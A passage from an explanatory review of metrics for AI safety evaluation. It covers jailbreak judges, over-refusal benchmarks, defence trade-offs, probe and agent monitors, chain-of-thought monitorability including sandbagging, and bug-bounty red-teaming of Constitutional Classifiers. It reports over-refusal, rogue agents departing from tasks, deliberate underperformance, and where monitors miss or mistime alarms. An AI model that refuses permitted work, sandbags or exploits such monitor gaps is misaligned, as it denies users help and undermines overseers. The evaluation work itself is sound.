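For the method that explains its refusals, the corrected success rate is (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 10%. But this correction needs many human labels. With 200 labelled harmless replies, an estimated false-positive rate of 15% could be off by about five points either way, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 16%, a range that includes the other method's 15%. About 1,200 labels would narrow the range to between 7.5% and 12.3%.

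### Six automated judges against human labels

Studies that test thousands of replies can't rely on human judges alone. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. Five used the same language model, so differences between them come mainly from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

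JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, agreed most closely with people on both datasets, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third. Their accuracies on JailbreakQR were 92.3%, 89.5% and 88.3%. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals and has 330 replies, of which people labelled 73 as successful attacks. The table also includes the JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict. Some of the table's figures are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and F1.

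| Judge, on JailMeter-Eva | Accuracy | F1 | False-positive rate | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | 22.1% |
| JADES | 95.2% | 0.893 | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 0.850 | 5.8% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 0.696 | 11.7% | 25.8% |

All three judges would give an overall success rate within four percentage points of the human figure, although JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES. JailbreakBench missed 18 successful attacks and counted 30 failed ones as successful, so its errors partly cancelled out. They might not cancel for a refusal method whose harmless replies are especially easy to mistake for harmful ones, so a roughly correct overall rate isn't enough to validate a judge.

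Repeated attempts would also make the differences much larger. If the model gave ten harmless replies that weren't refusals to each request, and the judge's errors were independent, JADES would wrongly count about a third of requests as successful attacks and JailbreakBench would wrongly count about 70%.

JADES made slightly fewer mistakes than StrongREJECT, 16 against 23. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same research group, which may have helped JADES on JailbreakQR, but it also led on JailMeter-Eva, which another group built. Mu suggests that the best judges do well because they divide the judgement into steps. That doesn't explain why HarmBench, which gives a single verdict, did better on JailMeter's own dataset than the JailMeter judge, which first extracts the relevant evidence from a reply.

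### Tests of over-refusal

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero under any accurate judge. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, usually on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests back to XSTest, which has 250 hand-written safe prompts. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

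Newer results conflict on how general this trade-off is. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no relationship across 72 models (−0.10). The choice of harmless prompts may explain the difference. *SSP-Bench* uses questions close to the boundary of what a model should answer, while the robot study uses benign instructions that most models had little trouble accepting. Even in the robot study, the more cautious versions within some model families over-refused more.

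Over-refusal tests can also give conflicting results. Models' results on *SSP-Bench*'s newly generated questions correlated weakly and negatively with their results on XSTest. The choice of topics also affects the overall refusal rate, since models refused 16.3% of *SSP-Bench*'s harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, grouped in sets of three that ask for the same kind of protein-design task. The benign version targets an ordinary human protein, another targets something from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version targets a toxin or tightly regulated organism. They scored each model by the Youden index, here the share of dual-use prompts it refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, but ranked seventh by overall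 refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, about 95% of all prompts. At that rate it must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones, so its index can't be above about 0.16.

This is good evidence against ranking models by refusal rate, but weaker evidence that Grok 4.20 is the best calibrated. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so some refusals that raise the index may be over-refusals. On 15 separate prompts with no legitimate purpose, Grok, Kimi, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time. Those seven models therefore differ mostly in which legitimate research they will help with.

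The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Across all models, it was 30.2% counting only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when also counting replies that hedged or left things out and a few that were empty or off-topic. Nine of 18 leading models often hedged or left things out when answering dual-use prompts, and a binary refusal score can't record these partial answers.

### Defences ranked on both measures

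*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between defences that make a model refuse more of everything and defences that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The first kind is like lowering a filter's threshold, and the second is like improving its ROC curve.

One study tested two defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. On one benchmark, the undefended model refused 14% of harmful requests and answered 97% of harmless ones. Safety fine-tuning raised refusals of harmful requests to 50% but cut answers to harmless ones to 88%. Having the model analyse the user's intention first raised both figures slightly, to 20% and 99%. Fine-tuning scores better if the two figures count equally. But if only 1% of requests were harmful, fine-tuning would refuse about 36 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one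 it refused, compared with intention analysis.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with seven others, all of which work while the model generates text. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which show the conflict across several methods. "Attacks stopped" is an average over seven kinds of attack, and XSTest and OKTest are over-refusal tests.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Over-refusal: XSTest | Over-refusal: OKTest | Mean over-refusal |
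|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERM | 98.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| AdaSteer | 91.7% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 69.6% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| InferAligner | 65.9% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| ROSE | 45.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| No defence | 41.4% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

AdaSteer was second best at stopping attacks but had the highest mean over-refusal. Among the seven older methods, the three that stopped the most attacks also over-refused the most, in the same order. However, AdaSteer ranks last on over-refusal entirely because of OKTest. On XSTest, it over-refused less than Jailbreak Antidote and InferAligner. Its high over-refusal also seems specific to this model, since on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 it was the best of the seven on both measures.

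On Qwen2.5, TERM leads on both measures, so it would rank first under any weighting of the two. But attack success can be misleading by itself. On Llama 3.1, one version of TERM with a component removed stopped 94.0% of attacks, more than any of the seven rivals, while refusing 83.4% of harmless prompts.

The ranking can also depend on which attacks are averaged. On Gemma 2, TERM stopped an average of 89.3% of attacks across seven kinds, AdaSteer 85.9% and Surgical 79.0%. Surgical stopped only 14% of attacks that encode the request. Without those attacks, Surgical comes first at 89.8% and TERM third at 87.5%. The average weights all seven kinds equally, but real attackers probably don't use them equally often.

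*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used a graded score instead of counting successes. A judge model rated each reply from 0 (no help) to 10 (full help), both for attacks on 33 models and for ordinary questions from Quora.

| Defence | Attacks: mean score | Attacks: replies scoring 8–10 | Ordinary questions: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
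| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |

RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization have lower mean scores on attacks than no defence, but they let through more replies with scores of 8 to 10. Their means are lower because both produce many more near-refusals and far fewer replies with middling scores. A company that mainly fears severe failures would do better with no defence than with either, even though both improve the mean.

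Llama Guard is by far the safest and the least helpful. Reš and colleagues rank defences by adding the changes in safety and helpfulness with equal weight, which puts AlcaTRAz ahead. If a point of safety were worth more than about 2.3 points of helpfulness, Llama Guard would rank first. But its score of 1.10 on ordinary questions probably reflects a fault in the set-up. A later version, Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged only 4.8% of benign items in Hu's tests. Reš and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on how they implemented Llama Guard. They trained AlcaTRAz to do well with the same judge that scored the final test, which may have inflated its results.

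### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described a training method that makes a refused-or-not score much less useful. They argue that refusal training depends too much on a prompt's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 model refused a bluntly worded question about igniting fireworks but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information. The researchers instead trained new models to judge the safety of the reply.

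During training, each reply earned a reward of

helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets something in between. A reply can also earn helpfulness by explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative. Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, a safe general outline 0.6 and a full answer 1, and that the full answer breaks the policy in a minor way and scores 0.5 for safety. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The flat refusal comes last here, but it would come first on a test that counts only refusals, and keyword matching might count the safe outline as a successful attack.

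Yuan and colleagues compared the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often than o3 when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. Because these models differ in many other ways, the paper also compared a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method was safer when intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the scale from 1 to 4.

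OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow more general information, which could make the new replies look safer to a grader that follows the policy. Human reviewers who didn't see the policy still rated the new method's replies safe slightly more often in the controlled comparison (90% against 87%). They found the new method's replies more helpful in 53% of cases and the old method's more helpful in 30%.

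The helpfulness score averages only safe replies, which can distort a ranking. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are risky. An old model answers all of them in full, so its replies to the risky half are unsafe and excluded from the average, and its helpfulness score is 4. A new model answers the easy half just as well and gives safe outlines worth 2 points to the risky half. Its score is 3, although it does better on every risky prompt. In the OpenAI results, this effect would have worked against the safer models, which makes their gains in helpfulness more convincing.

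Counting only the more harmful replies can also change which model looks safer. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. At those rates, GPT-5 Thinking could have given up to 2.9 times as many unsafe replies as o3 and still produced fewer moderately or highly harmful ones. It gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so it did better on both measures.

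The choice of metric mattered more in the controlled pair. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the new method was slightly less safe than the old one, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less severe. They may be right, but the share of unsafe replies that are severe also falls when a model produces more minor failures and just as many severe ones. A better comparison is the number of severely unsafe replies per thousand prompts.

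The later paper *ALTSTEER* aims to make refusals more constructive without changing when a model refuses. If it succeeds, the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate should stay the same, and only a measure of how useful the refusals are would show any improvement.

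## Monitors that watch long conversations and agents

A monitor that follows an agent makes many decisions during one task, so its error rates depend on whether the evaluator measures them per token, per step, per conversation or task, or per user per month. False alarms that are rare per step can be common per task, and changing the unit can also change which monitor looks better.

### From steps to tasks and users

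Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, which is Filter B's rate, and an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 18%

A user who runs ten such tasks has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. At Filter A's rate of 5% per step, nearly every task would set off a false alarm. To interrupt no more than 0.1% of 200-step tasks, a monitor can wrongly flag at most about one harmless step in 200,000.

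Real errors are rarely independent, because a monitor that misreads a file name will probably misread it every time. If errors aren't independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step could mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of 200-step tasks have a false alarm. This range is wide enough to reverse the ranking of two monitors. For example, in 1,000 harmless tasks of 200 steps each, one monitor might raise 200 false alarms at random, while another raises 400 that all fall in the same 20 tasks. The second has twice the false-positive rate per step but interrupts 2% of tasks instead of 18%.

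A monitor's recall per task also rises with the number of harmful steps in the task. Again assuming independence, a monitor that catches 30% of harmful steps would catch 97% of tasks that contain ten of them, but only 30% of tasks that contain one.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Many probes score every token, so developers have to combine the token scores into one score per conversation. Taking the highest score lets errors accumulate, while averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long text, as it did for some of the Gemini probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining token scores. Plain and weighted averages worked best overall, probably because the task depends on the whole conversation.

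The task was to detect conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a model's answer or action could have serious consequences. These conversations needn't be harmful. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and were trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples. On six other datasets, their average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best type of probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, about a millionth of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs. This comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation, so its activations require no extra computation.

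At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor 55%. The ranking also changed. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompted model had higher recall at 1%. (The size of the AUROC gap is unclear, because the paper gives the prompted model's average as 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in another. The second figure would make it a tie.)

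McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the other monitors could not work alone if false alarms affected users directly. They suggest using a probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, with a larger model checking what it flags. But the larger model would have to read at least 20% to 40% of ordinary traffic, so the total compute saving would be at most about 2.5-fold to fivefold, not a millionfold. The test sets were easier than real traffic because the researchers removed conversations with ambiguous stakes.

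### From a good score to a usable alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audits what happens when someone has to set a probe's threshold in advance. For each of four tests, including one based on the high-stakes data, Gao specified the unit that a false alarm interrupts, then checked whether there were enough harmless units to set a threshold, whether recall was good at that threshold, and whether the false-positive rate stayed within its limit on new data.

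The monitors in the table combine a probe with a text-based monitor. The actual false-positive rates are in brackets.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals by a chat model | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Successful injections in AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
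| Failures by a web agent | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The web-agent test had only 23 independent harmless units for setting a threshold. Gao calculates that it takes 59 to be 95% confident of staying under a 5% limit, and 29 for a 10% limit. The earlier 3/f rule applies here to whole tasks, so a limit of 0.1% of tasks would require about 3,000 complete harmless tasks, however many steps each has.

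In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each task ten times, and the ten attempts counted as one case. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 when every attempt counted separately, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which an injection succeeded. The number of attempts seems to matter a lot. The text-based monitor caught 2 of 38 successful cases with ten attempts per case, and 5 of 14 with one attempt per case and a new threshold. These samples are small, and the ten-attempt figures are a poor guide for a company whose agents never retry a task.

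Thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate on AgentDojo at or below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20%. Gao puts the chance of an excess this large at about 0.2% if the new cases had resembled the ones used to set the thresholds. So a change of tasks can shift the false-positive rate, much as model updates did for frozen probes.

No monitor reached Gao's target of 80% recall at both false-positive limits. For high-stakes conversations, this is partly because the threshold was very cautious. With 69 harmless conversations, the rule for the 5% limit set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. The 64% recall is therefore closer to recall at a 1% false-positive rate than at 5%.

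Gao also trained a refusal probe to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%. Training for low false-positive rates can help, but this experiment is weak evidence because Gao had already seen the test results.

### Catching a rogue agent in time

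An alarm that comes after an agent has deleted a database counts as a success in ordinary recall. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured timing on records of coding agents, some of which depart from their assigned task in a harmful way. Annotators marked the first rogue step in each of these runs. The early intervention rate is

runs first flagged at the rogue step or up to three steps later / all rogue runs flagged

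An alarm before the rogue step gets no credit because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet. The main test has 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. The last column shows how many rogue runs each monitor caught within the window, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Early intervention rate | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 95% | 0.89 | 92 |
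| StaticGuard (847 text patterns) | 86.1% | 77.8% | 54% | 0.23 | 21 |
| HybridGuard (patterns, then the judge) | 75.9% | 44.4% | 66% | 0.40 | 33 |
| ConstraintGuard (behavioural rules) | 24.1% | 25.0% | 50% | 0.08 | 2 |

StaticGuard ranks above HybridGuard on recall but below it on timing. StaticGuard's first alarm comes five steps before the rogue step on average, and its early intervention rate is about what an alarm at a random step would get (0.24). Felicia and colleagues write, correctly in principle, that accuracy, recall and F1 can't reveal the timing gap between StaticGuard and the judge. In this test, though, accuracy and F1 rank the four monitors in the same order as the early intervention rate does, and only recall ranks them differently.

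The early intervention rate leaves out rogue runs that a monitor never flags, so it can make a monitor that misses more of them look better. Among three language models used as judges, o4-mini has the highest early intervention rate (0.97), followed by Claude Opus 4 (0.93) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.89). Their order on recall is the opposite, at 88%, 93% and 95%. But they caught almost the same number of rogue runs in time (92, 93 and 92), because GPT-4.1-mini's extra detections came too early or too late to count. For most purposes, the share of all rogue runs caught in time is a better measure, and Felicia and colleagues also report it.

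Only the first alarm in each run counts. This makes sense if an alarm stops the agent, but it underrates a monitor that sends an alert and keeps watching, because a later, well-timed alarm adds nothing to the score.

The judge's 5.6% false-positive rate is per run, and runs in the dataset average about 13 steps. If its errors were independent across steps, it would raise a false alarm in about 60% of 200-step tasks. The rate also depends heavily on the test data. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean runs and StaticGuard 18.6%, reversing their order on the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had used the larger set's templates to develop the detection patterns. This explains StaticGuard's low rate on the larger set better than it explains the judge's high rate.

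*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule for timing. It gives a monitor credit only if the first alarm comes strictly before the first step that would cause concrete harm. On ASSE-Security, a set of agent runs involving risks such as data leaks, recall and this measure rank three monitors in completely different orders.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | First alarm before the harmful step |
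|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 32.5% | 6.0% |
| DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| TRACES | 72.8% | 36.1% | 48.4% |

A monitor can do well on this measure by raising alarms indiscriminately. Skipping one stage of DreamGuard's training raised its score from 34.8% to 63.0%, but the resulting monitor flagged 92% of safe runs. The measure also undervalues monitors like PolicyGuard because it ignores alarms at the harmful step itself. Those alarms would still prevent the harm, since Lin and colleagues have the monitors check each action before the agent carries it out. Counting alarms at or before the harmful step would fix this, as long as the evaluator also reports false alarms per task.

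Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds for each task, using the highest score in each safe run. Its false-positive rate was 3.7% on the benchmark those runs came from, but between 9.8% and 29.4% on the other three.

### Scores for monitoring a model's reasoning

Some monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI researchers introduced a score in 2025 for how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from this text. *g-mean²* is the square of the geometric mean of recall and the true-negative rate, or, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) puts it, simply their product:

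g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

Filter A would have a g-mean² of 0.90 and Filter B 0.70. Flagging everything or nothing scores zero, which is an advantage over F1, and flagging at random scores at most 0.25. Neither g-mean² nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends on prevalence, but g-mean² needs only yes-or-no verdicts and is computed at the monitor's existing operating point.

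This makes g-mean² a poor guide for choosing an alarm. At Filter A's rates, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate lowers the score as much as a one-point rise in recall raises it. When harm is rare, g-mean² therefore weights each missed harm far more heavily than each false alarm, by the same ratio as accuracy on a balanced test. The score is more useful for comparing how much different models' reasoning reveals to a monitor.

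Leaving out false alarms can change the result of a comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether monitors detect when a nudge in the prompt has changed a model's behaviour. In one setting, recall was 11 points higher when the nudge was explicit than when it was implicit. But false alarms also increased, so g-mean², which accounts for both, was almost the same (0.496 against 0.486). The harmless cases differed between the two conditions, so explicit nudges may still be easier to detect.

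When a test adds a hint or nudge, recall needs an adjustment because the model would sometimes give the hinted answer without it. Suppose it gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 45% of the hinted answers as caused by the hint, its adjusted recall is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that this is an upper bound. The flagged 45% could include all of the 40% that the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor's true recall is only 0.05/0.60, or about 8%.

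Studies also handle false alarms differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts them in runs with and without the hint, while *Learning to Be Monitored* counts them only in runs with the hint. The "monitorability score" in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) keeps the adjusted recall but omits false alarms, so a monitor that always blamed the hint would get a perfect score.

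The choice of test problems can also create a false trend. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which OpenAI's g-mean² seemed to fall late in a model's training. The researchers had kept every problem on which the intervention appeared to increase sandbagging, but chance produces an apparent increase on about half the problems where the intervention has no effect. They now use some runs to select problems and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few valid problems remained late in training to report a score.

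Other measures assess the reasoning itself rather than a monitor's errors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. These ratings can help a developer notice that reasoning is becoming harder to read, but they can't predict how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

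Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the apparent effect of training models to reason more briefly depended on the measure used. By g-mean², monitoring mostly worked as well as before, except when the reasoning became very much shorter. They also measured how much reading a model's reasoning helped a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. That share fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, and for one model it dropped from 38% to about 21% when the reasoning became roughly 70% shorter. The results differed mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes their answers harder to predict however complete the reasoning is.

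## Choosing a metric for a deployment

The right metric for a filter depends mostly on what happens to the items it flags. A flag can block a user, send a conversation to a human reviewer or trigger a more expensive check, and a false alarm does far more damage in some of these cases than in others. Flores and colleagues sorted metrics by whether the number of flags is limited and whether the threshold is known. The table below starts from five common deployments instead.

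| Deployment | Metric | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking of all traffic | Recall at a false-positive limit set on real traffic | How many wrong blocks users will tolerate |
| Review by a team of fixed size | Precision and recall among the K highest-scoring cases | K, the number of cases the team can read |
| Cheap first stage that passes cases on | Recall at a set escalation rate | How much traffic the next stage can check |
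| Rare catastrophic misuse | Severity-weighted recall under determined attack | Which harms count, and how much worse some are than others |
| Support for people at risk | Miss rate and false-alarm rate, each with its own cost | What the system does when it flags someone |

### Automatic blocking

When a filter blocks people without a human check, too many false alarms make the product unusable. The company should therefore set a limit on false alarms first and then look for the highest recall within that limit.

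For example, Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on data that a language model generates from a "constitution", the developers' plain-language list of rules about what is allowed and what is restricted. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair with the highest recall on a set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits on the false-positive rate. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, and it had to stay at or below 5% on single-turn WildChat queries.

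With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

A 5% limit would be far too loose for real traffic, but it is more reasonable on OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because few users send many of those. Nobody can work out the refusal rate on real traffic from the rate on a test set. Cunningham and colleagues set two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on real traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A company that already has traffic should use it to set the threshold.

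Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of almost 90%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% comes from a sample of whole conversations, each of which can contain many queries, and the classifiers guarded against different sets of weapons. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs they tested in between.

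To set the limit, a company can start with how often a regular user would accept being wrongly blocked. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would be wrongly blocked about once every two months at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, once a month at Filter B's rate, and 50 times a month at Filter A's.

An average over all users can hide a group that fares much worse. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, although all were held to the same limit on WildChat. Sharma and colleagues also found a larger rise in false positives on chemistry questions. Companies with many scientists as customers need a separate limit for them.

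*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines missed harm and wrongly blocked requests as separate quantities and argues that reducing one tends to increase the other, but its main metric, weighted F1, conceals this trade-off. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign items in proportion to how many of each the test contains. The paper justifies this weighting on the grounds that benign requests are more common in practice. But on traffic with 100 harmful requests per million, using no filter at all would give the highest weighted F1, at 0.9999, compared with 0.9994 for Filter B and 0.974 for Filter A.

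### A review team of fixed size

Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000. Filter B flags about 1,070 conversations, including 70 harmful ones, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them at random would find about 65. Filter A flags about 50,000, including 95 harmful ones, so reviewers who read 1,000 of those at random would find about two. Reviewers would have to read roughly 37,000 conversations a day before they found more harmful ones with A than with B.

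If both filters flag enough cases to fill the team's day, precision and recall among the top K always rank the filters the same way, because both metrics depend only on how many harmful cases the reviewers find. It is still worth reporting both, since precision shows how much of the reviewers' time goes on harmless cases and recall shows what share of the harmful cases they never see.

If the filter gives scores, reviewers can use them to choose which conversations to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own replies and assigns the conversation a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations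 that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These are good results, but a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations per million, ten times what the team in the example can read. A more useful figure for that team would be the share of high-priority conversations among the 1,000 with the highest priority scores.

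The labels also came from another model, so the 78% measures agreement with that model. A case that both systems missed wouldn't lower the figure, and one that only the self-assessment caught would count as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its "false alarms" may well be real misuse.

### A cheap first stage

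False alarms from a first-stage filter cost computing time rather than annoying users, as long as a better classifier makes the final decision. The total cost per exchange is

first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The system therefore used about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. Doubling the escalation rate would have raised the total by less than a quarter.

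Their final system uses a probe as its first stage. The probe needs almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which therefore accounts for nearly all of the system's compute. Doubling that percentage would nearly double the total, but the system would still use only about a quarter as much compute as the two-stage system.

Precision is a poor metric for the first stage of a two-stage filter. If 100 exchanges per million are harmful and the first stage escalates 10% of traffic, at most one escalated exchange in 1,000 can be harmful, even with perfect recall. Recall matters much more, because the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first doesn't escalate. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%.

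The evaluator should measure the recall of the whole system, since the first stage that performs best alone may not perform best in combination with the other stages. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's stopped more attacks and used less compute than averaging two classifiers' scores. Their final system uses a similar weighted average for the exchanges it escalates.

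### Rare catastrophic misuse

Recall on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading when attackers keep trying and use whatever works. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 0.5% of the attackers' queries succeeded when a sample was re-run, but nine of the 113 reports they submitted contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten target questions. No report contained answers to all ten, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

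Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it works on every step.

Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares three of their designs. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, and the two-stage system puts a classifier that uses less compute in front of a similar exchange classifier.

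| | Exchange classifier | Two-stage system | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.00885 | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |
| Jailbreaks that answered every question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier and the two-stage system have nearly equal numbers of vulnerabilities per query. The exchange classifier looks stronger when measured by the average time attackers needed to find a vulnerability, which was only 33 hours for the two-stage system. The two-stage system looks stronger on universal jailbreaks, because attackers found one only in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

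None of these differences is reliable. The tests found only two and five vulnerabilities, so the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the two-stage system's rate to six times that rate. If universal jailbreaks were equally likely per query in both systems, a single one would turn up in the exchange classifier's test 28% of the time. The final system's lower rate is no more certain, since a system as strong as the two-stage one would do at least that well about half the time.

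The zero in the table also depends on who was attacking, as much as on the system itself. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the program before testing the two-stage system, so the two vulnerability rates would be hard to compare even with much larger counts. They raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. They also gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and access that didn't use up credits. Attackers may have reported fewer narrow jailbreaks because these paid less, and may have sent more queries per idea because access was free. Both would reduce the vulnerability rate, while the sample questions would probably increase it.

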